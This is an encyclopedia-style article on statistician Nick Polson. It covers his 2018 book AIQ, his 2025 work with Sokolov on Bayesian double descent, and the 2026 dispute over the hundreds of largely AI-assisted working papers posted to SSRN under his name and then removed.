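*AIQ* came out in Britain on 3 May 2018, according to Penguin's *AIQ* (2018), and in the United States on 15 May, according to NetGalley's *AIQ* (2018). Polson and Walter Dixon read the Penguin audiobook. In an October 2018 interview, Chicago Booth's *New book recounts origins, mechanisms of artificial intelligence* (2018), Polson discussed the book's contents but did not explain why he and Scott wrote it. The publishers' descriptions give the book's premise but also no reason for writing it.

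*AIQ* starts from the premise that people need to know how intelligent machines work to understand the modern world. Polson and Scott argue that the central ideas are old, some dating back hundreds of years, and that faster computers and much more data have made them powerful. The title combines AI and IQ because, in their view, people need both. Scott gave a broader version of the argument on American television, as the University of Texas at Austin's *Dr. James Scott featured in the College of Natural Science News* reports. He said that the industrial revolution extended people's physical abilities, the computers of the mid-20th century extended their powers of deduction, and AI would extend their ability to find patterns.

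The book teaches through stories about historical figures and uses few equations. Its first chapter, "The Refugee", is about a Hungarian émigré who used conditional probability to protect aircraft in the Second World War, according to the excerpt in Macmillan's *AIQ*. The émigré was the statistician Abraham Wald, whose problem was that the air force could examine only the planes that came back.

Suppose 100 planes are hit in the engine and 40 return, while 100 are hit in the fuselage and 95 return. The engine needs armour more, because the probability of returning given a hit there is only 40%, compared with 95% for the fuselage. Looking only at the planes that return would suggest the opposite, since fuselage damage is more than twice as common among them. The chapter then discusses how technology companies use conditional probability to personalise their services. For example, a film recommendation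 can depend on the probability that someone will like one film given that they liked another.

The extracts from newspaper reviews that the publishers chose to print were favourable. Sam Kean wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that grounding AI in familiar methods made it "seem less alien". James McConnachie of *The Sunday Times* found the book "entertaining and persuasive" and a model of how to make data science accessible. *The Times* also called it entertaining, but described it as "the case for the defence" of AI. A review on the blog Mal Warwick on Books, *how artificial intelligence works*, recommends the book for showing how logical AI is. It also notes that Polson and Scott don't spend time on how many jobs AI might eliminate, though Macmillan's description of the book lists jobs among the public's worries about AI.

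Endorsements are weaker evidence because publishers solicit them. The most prominent endorsements of *AIQ* came from Steven Levitt, who co-wrote *Freakonomics* and was then an economist at the University of Chicago, and from the statistician David Spiegelhalter.

### Polson's views on AI in 2018

In the Booth interview of 17 October 2018, Polson said that deep learning did not seem to have a limit, citing chess, image recognition and a program that had written new *Game of Thrones* chapters. He added that computers learn "that" something is so, not "how" it is so. When asked what machines were bad at, he mentioned drinking coffee, because picking up and tilting a hot liquid is difficult for a robot.

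He also warned that an algorithm is only as good as its data, and that biased input produces biased output. His other worry was "infinite content", meaning that services such as Netflix, Spotify and Facebook could supply so much material that people spent too long on it. He claimed that researchers could see effects of dementia from this, but named no study. As an example of a response, he cited the Chinese technology company Tencent, which had limited how long children could play one of its games.

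Polson told the interviewer, again without naming the study, that an algorithm had "with ease" beaten 23 top radiologists at judging whether images showed cancer. He attributed this to practice, saying that people do 10,000 hours and computers do 10 billion.

The evidence of Polson's views on regulation is second-hand. In his endorsement of *AIQ*, Spiegelhalter wrote that Polson and Scott were clear about the risks of algorithms and about society's need "to scrutinise and even regulate their use". Polson did not discuss regulation in the Booth interview, including whether governments should impose limits like Tencent's. The interview also did not cover whether people might lose control of AI.

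### Double descent

Seven years after *AIQ*, Polson and Sokolov returned to the question of why very large models work. Statisticians traditionally expected the error on new data to fall as a model grew, then rise once the model began to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues documented that the error may fall again if the model keeps growing after it can fit the training data perfectly, a pattern called double descent.

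*Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025) demonstrates double descent by fitting polynomials, curves built from successive powers of x, to 20 noisy points from a wave. A straight line is too simple to follow the wave, but a polynomial of degree 5 follows it well. At degree 20 there are about as many coefficients as points, and the curve hits every point but swings wildly between them. At degree 50 the curve still hits every point, but its error on new data is lower than at degree 20.

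The improvement comes from how the computer picks a curve. With 51 coefficients and 20 points, infinitely many curves fit perfectly, and the standard method chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Extra coefficients can make that sum smaller. For example, if the coefficients must add up to 2, a single coefficient of 2 has a square of 4, while four coefficients of 0.5 have squares that add up to 1.

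Polson and Sokolov conclude that a user can skip the search for the best size and get "a good model for free". The experiment, as they describe it, supports a weaker claim, because it compares degree 50 with the very poor result at degree 20, not with the well-chosen degree 5.

Double descent seems to conflict with a basic feature of Bayesian statistics. The marginal likelihood, the average probability a model assigns to the data, tends to favour simple models. Polson and Sokolov illustrate this with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. An arithmetic rule with two parameters (start at −1 and keep adding 4) fits it perfectly, and so does a cubic equation with four parameters, which can pass through any four points.

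Suppose the starting number and the step can each be any whole number from −50 to 50, all equally likely. There are 101² = 10,201 combinations, and only one produces the sequence, so the marginal likelihood of the arithmetic rule is 1/10,201, or about 0.000098. Polson and Sokolov give no figure for the cubic, and a note in the paper calls the original version of that example "unclear and potentially flawed". But a figure can be calculated by giving each of the cubic's four coefficients the same 101 possible values. That makes about 104 million combinations, and again only one works. The data therefore favour the arithmetic rule by 10,201 to 1, even if both rules were equally likely beforehand. The cubic has a lower marginal likelihood because it spreads its probability over so many sequences that did not occur. The exact ratio depends on the ranges chosen for the parameters.

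Polson and Sokolov argue that a model with far more parameters than data can predict well when the prior holds most of the parameters near zero, because their number is then a poor measure of flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion, a common shortcut for the marginal likelihood, subtracts (k/2) log n for a model with k parameters and n observations. It penalizes every parameter fully, including those that the prior barely allows to move, so it fails when parameters outnumber observations.

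One of their formulas shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each coefficient in an infinite list is observed with noise of variance 0.01, and the prior variance is 0.25 for the first coefficient and a quarter of the previous value for each one after that. The Bayesian estimate keeps 96% of the first observation and 86% of the second, but only 9% of the fifth and 2% of the sixth. Across all coefficients, these shares sum to about 2.8, so the model has roughly the flexibility of one with three parameters, even though it has infinitely many.

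A large model can therefore predict well with a suitable prior, although the marginal likelihood is still higher for a simpler model that explains the data equally well. Whether the second descent appears depends largely on the prior, and Polson and Sokolov suggest that double descent "may be partly a mirage" produced by the choice of prior. This extends their 2017 argument, since the penalties used in training large networks are also priors.

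Their analysis does not establish that this is why modern networks succeed. It deals mainly with polynomials and other models in which each coefficient multiplies a fixed function, as Chicago Booth's *Why AI Models Work When Theory Suggests They Shouldn’t* points out. Researchers have seen double descent most prominently in huge neural networks. Polson and Sokolov outline an extension to networks that learn those functions from data, but the marginal likelihood is then much harder to compute, and they leave open which priors suit such models.

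## The working papers of 2026 and the dispute over AI authorship

The dispute concerns papers that appeared under Polson's name on the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), an online repository of working papers owned by Elsevier. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, went through the list of these papers on 27 August 2026. He found one from December 2023, one from March 2024, and nothing more until 9 March 2026. Less than six months later, the list had more than 250 entries.

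### From the first post to the removal

Auyon Siddiq, an associate professor at UCLA's business school, raised the matter first. 李 and 安 report that Siddiq wrote on social media on 18 August that a tenured Chicago professor had released 200 papers that year and submitted at least one to a journal. On 26 August, Horpedahl reported in Economist Writing Every Day that he had counted 258 papers since January, including 104 in August and six that day. Just over 100 of the 258 listed Sokolov as a co-author. Horpedahl assumed that AI had helped but accused nobody of wrongdoing. He thought that any one of the papers read like normal academic work that might take a few months.

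On 27 August, Gelman wrote on his blog that "Theories of Human Connection", an 80-page paper by Polson and Sokolov, did not read like normal academic work to him. Gelman added that Polson had done solid work for years, and said he could not tell what had happened.

The same day, Fung (2026) pointed out in *What can one believe?* that the profile showed 262 papers and about 7,000 downloads but no citations, and called this a red flag. The lack of citations is a weak warning sign because few researchers would have had time to cite the papers. About 100 of them were less than four weeks old, and nearly all the rest had been online for less than six months.

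Fung also noticed that Polson's university home page linked to a different SSRN profile, which had 16 papers, the latest from 2018. Fung took this as strong evidence that the profile with 262 papers was not the real one, and Gelman too considered impersonation. Sokolov replied in the comments under Gelman's post that the named researchers had produced and posted the papers themselves. It is unclear why Polson had two profiles. Their dates don't overlap, so he may have returned to SSRN after five years and opened a new account.

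The papers began to disappear from SSRN while people were still discussing them. Gelman's second post of 27 August, *The incredible shrinking SSRN page* (2026), tracks the list as it fell from 259 papers to 99, then 44, then a single paper on the pricing of AI infrastructure. The page then disappeared too. Gelman did not know who was responsible. Sokolov later wrote that SSRN had removed the papers and the authors' accounts.

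The *Washington Post* covered the story on 23 September, according to *美教授利用AI 9個月發200論文 引發質疑* (台灣大紀元, 2026), a report in the Taiwanese edition of the *Epoch Times*. Two days later, *이게 가능해?* (김, 2026), in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, reported that SSRN said it had deleted 257 of Polson's papers and frozen the account that posted them.

### Why the counts differ

| Date in 2026 | Source | Papers | What the number covers |
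|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Siddiq | 200 | Papers released that year |
| 26 August | Horpedahl | 258 | SSRN papers from 2026 |
| 27 August | Fung | 262 | The whole SSRN profile |
| 27 August | Gelman | 259 | The profile before it visibly shrank |
| 25 September | 김 | 257 | Papers SSRN said it had deleted |

Horpedahl counted 258 papers, all from 2026. Fung's total for the profile a day later, 262, equals that count plus two papers that had since appeared and two from 2023 and 2024. Gelman's figure of 259 does not fit, perhaps because the removals had already begun. Welborn (2026), in *Publisher Removes 200 papers University of Chicago Statistician Wrote*, a link to a College Fix report of 16 October, gives 253 and says that the publisher "retracts" the papers. That word usually refers to journal articles, and these were working papers.

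The numbers are hard to recheck now that the profile is gone. SSRN profiles sometimes keep more of a record. In an unrelated case, *36 Preprints Withdrawn* (Bik, 2026) describes a profile that still listed all 36 of another author's preprints in late November, each marked as withdrawn.

The differences hardly affect the rate. Polson had posted 258 papers by 26 August, the 238th day of the year, or about 1.1 a day. The first went up on 9 March, and he posted 154 by the end of July, or about one a day. He posted the other 104 in the first 26 days of August, or four a day. For comparison, Horpedahl found 15 publications and new working papers in 2026 for Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate whom economists regard as extremely productive.

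The papers were also long. Horpedahl cited examples of 27, 32 and 58 pages. At 30 pages each, the August papers alone would total more than 3,000 pages.

### How the authors used AI

*AIQ* had argued that people need both human and artificial intelligence. The 2026 dispute was largely about how much each had contributed to the papers. Sokolov, who had by then been writing with Polson for more than a decade, gave the only detailed first-hand account.

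Sokolov denied that he and Polson had asked a chatbot for a 30-page paper and uploaded the result. In his comments, which 李 and 安 also summarise, he wrote that many of the papers began as ideas, notes, mathematical derivations, code or partial drafts, some of them years old, and that the authors then used AI repeatedly to develop the material and write it up. He said other papers were newer and relied on AI much more heavily, and that both the process and the authors' involvement varied from paper to paper.

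He did not say how many of the papers belonged to each group, and Gelman assumed that most were of the newer kind. A little evidence suggests that some of the themes were older. The March 2024 paper was called "AI and Vivekananda", after the Hindu monk, and "Theories of Human Connection" discussed him among other thinkers two years later. Dated drafts would be much better evidence, because an old interest in a subject does not show that the authors had already done the work.

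Sokolov conceded that some of the papers might contain errors and that their quality was uneven. He also agreed that the authors had not disclosed their use of AI consistently, and should have done so wherever AI did a substantial share of the work. Gelman had proposed a footnote on the first page of each paper explaining how the authors produced it, with the prompts in an appendix.

Disclosure matters because a polished paper used to be some evidence of effort, but a chatbot can write fluently about a result that nobody has checked. A reader who doesn't know how a paper was produced may therefore trust it too much. Credit is also in question. 李 and 安 describe a 4 September Reddit discussion in which users asked how far someone can count as an author if AI did most of the research and writing.

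Sokolov rejected Gelman's description of the papers as "fake". Gelman considers a paper fake if someone prompts a chatbot and presents the output as their own writing without saying so. Sokolov replied that these were genuine preprints by the people named on them, and that a flawed preprint is not a fake one. They disagreed partly about the word's meaning and partly about the facts, since Gelman's definition fits a paper that came mostly from prompts, and Sokolov denied that many of the papers were produced that way. His concession on disclosure supports part of Gelman's complaint but doesn't show how many papers the complaint applies to.

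As a counterexample, Sokolov pointed to a paper about a dispute between two chess grandmasters. The paper had gone through several rounds of review before appearing in *CHANCE*, a publication of the American Statistical Association. But it dates from December 2023, so it is weak evidence about the papers posted in 2026.

### Checks of individual papers

"Theories of Human Connection" has received by far the closest reading. Its abstract describes a synthesis of fourteen thinkers from biology, economics, game theory, spiritual traditions and other fields, but the preface lists sixteen, including Polson. Gelman's main objection was to a chapter that repeats the psychologist John Gottman's claim that he can predict divorce with more than 90% accuracy. Critics say Gottman's team did not properly test the predictions on new couples. A formula fitted to couples whose outcomes are already known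 will look more accurate than it is, because it can fit noise in the data.

Sokolov accepted this criticism. He wrote that he and Polson had relied on a peer-reviewed paper reporting 93% accuracy, had not known about the objection, and would correct the passage.

An anonymous commenter on Gelman's blog then listed further problems, with page numbers. The commenter said that the quotations opening four chapters do not appear in the books the paper cites for them, and that the paper credits researchers with findings they did not report. The list also included an equation meant to show how contradictory messages damage a relationship. According to the commenter, it adds the damage instead of subtracting it, so worse messages produce a stronger connection. Other readers said that a detection program had flagged the comment itself as AI-generated, but anyone with the four books could check the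 quotations regardless of how the comment was written. If the list is right, the errors go well beyond the one that Sokolov conceded, and checking the quotations before posting would have caught several of them.

Gelman also skimmed "Bayes with No Shame", a paper on statistical prediction that Polson had posted on a different repository on 24 August, and thought it looked much more like real research. Sokolov cited this as a reason not to judge hundreds of varied manuscripts together.

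He had a point. Gelman guessed that the papers as a whole had negative value because people would waste time on them, but he acknowledged that he had looked at only one. He had picked it because the title caught his eye, and its subject is far from Polson's field. Horpedahl's more favourable impression did not come from a systematic check either. Experts could have learned much more from reading 20 or 30 papers chosen at random, but removing them made that harder. One defender of the authors complained in the comments that the papers should have stayed up for people to analyse and improve. Gelman replied that the authors could post them elsewhere and that he would share the link.

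### Three explanations for the volume

Horpedahl was mainly worried about reviewing. AI lets academics write far more, but referees have little more time than before, and many journals ask them not to upload unpublished manuscripts to an AI program. Two months earlier, Jessica (2026) had described the same shortage in computer science in a post on Gelman's blog, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*. Submissions to ACL, a leading venue for research on language and computing, had risen from about 10,000 to more than 17,000 in a cycle. The machine learning journal *TMLR* was receiving 500 papers every 19 days, compared with about every 60 days in the past.

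Jessica argues that overloaded reviewers make more mistakes, which rewards careless submissions. If a weak paper has a one-in-ten chance of being accepted, someone who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. It is less clear how far this applies to Polson. A working paper on SSRN takes up no referee's time until its authors submit it to a journal, and Siddiq had mentioned only "at least one" such submission.

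In September 2026 the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham published estimates of how much of the text in economics papers was written by AI. Repositories also have to cope with the volume of papers. On 1 October arXiv, a repository used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap response to AI. It reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

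The economist Michael Makowsky offered a different explanation on 22 August in "Intellectual Squatting", a post on the blog that published Horpedahl's count. He argued that having an idea is quick, but working it out well enough to convince other researchers can take years. With AI, someone could turn each idea into a paper within hours and have a dated record of being first. The paper might be poor or even wrong, but that person could still ask for credit if somebody else later did the work properly. According to 李 and 安, Makowsky compared this to setting down a block of marble with a sketch taped to it and then claiming a share of the finished statue.

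He presented this as conjecture and did not claim to know Polson's motives. He also did not rule out a hoax like that of the physicist Alan Sokal, who in 1996 got a deliberately nonsensical article published in a cultural studies journal. Sokolov defended the papers as serious work and promised a correction, which makes a hoax very unlikely.

Sokolov said that AI had let the authors finish material that had built up over many years. A backlog would explain a sudden burst of papers on many subjects, but so would writing many new papers quickly, and by his account the collection included both old and new work. A backlog is also consistent with Makowsky's conjecture, because people can publish old notes to establish that they had an idea first. Gelman suggested that Polson could serve readers better with a single article, in his own words, on the 258 ideas and why they matter.

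### SSRN's reason and the responses

The only reason SSRN is reported to have given, in 김's article, is that uploads of Polson's papers had surged over the previous month. This explains why the account attracted attention, but it does not establish that the papers broke a rule. Sokolov wrote that when he asked SSRN why it had removed the papers, it said it could not share the specific reasons. A commenter on Gelman's blog noted that SSRN screens for undisclosed AI use under its published policy. That may have played a part, though SSRN has not publicly said so.

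Polson had not responded publicly by 29 September, according to 李 and 安. Later, a contributor to Gelman's blog wrote in the comments that Polson and an unnamed associate had emailed a critique of Siddiq's research to Siddiq's collaborators and dean. The contributor called the critique AI-written and quoted a passage stating that its arguments concern only the published research and should be judged on their merits. The contributor had co-written a statement with Siddiq that, according to the critique, concerned AI-assisted papers by the critique's authors, and is therefore not a neutral witness.

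Neither Chicago Booth nor George Mason appears to have announced an inquiry or a finding about the papers by early December 2026.
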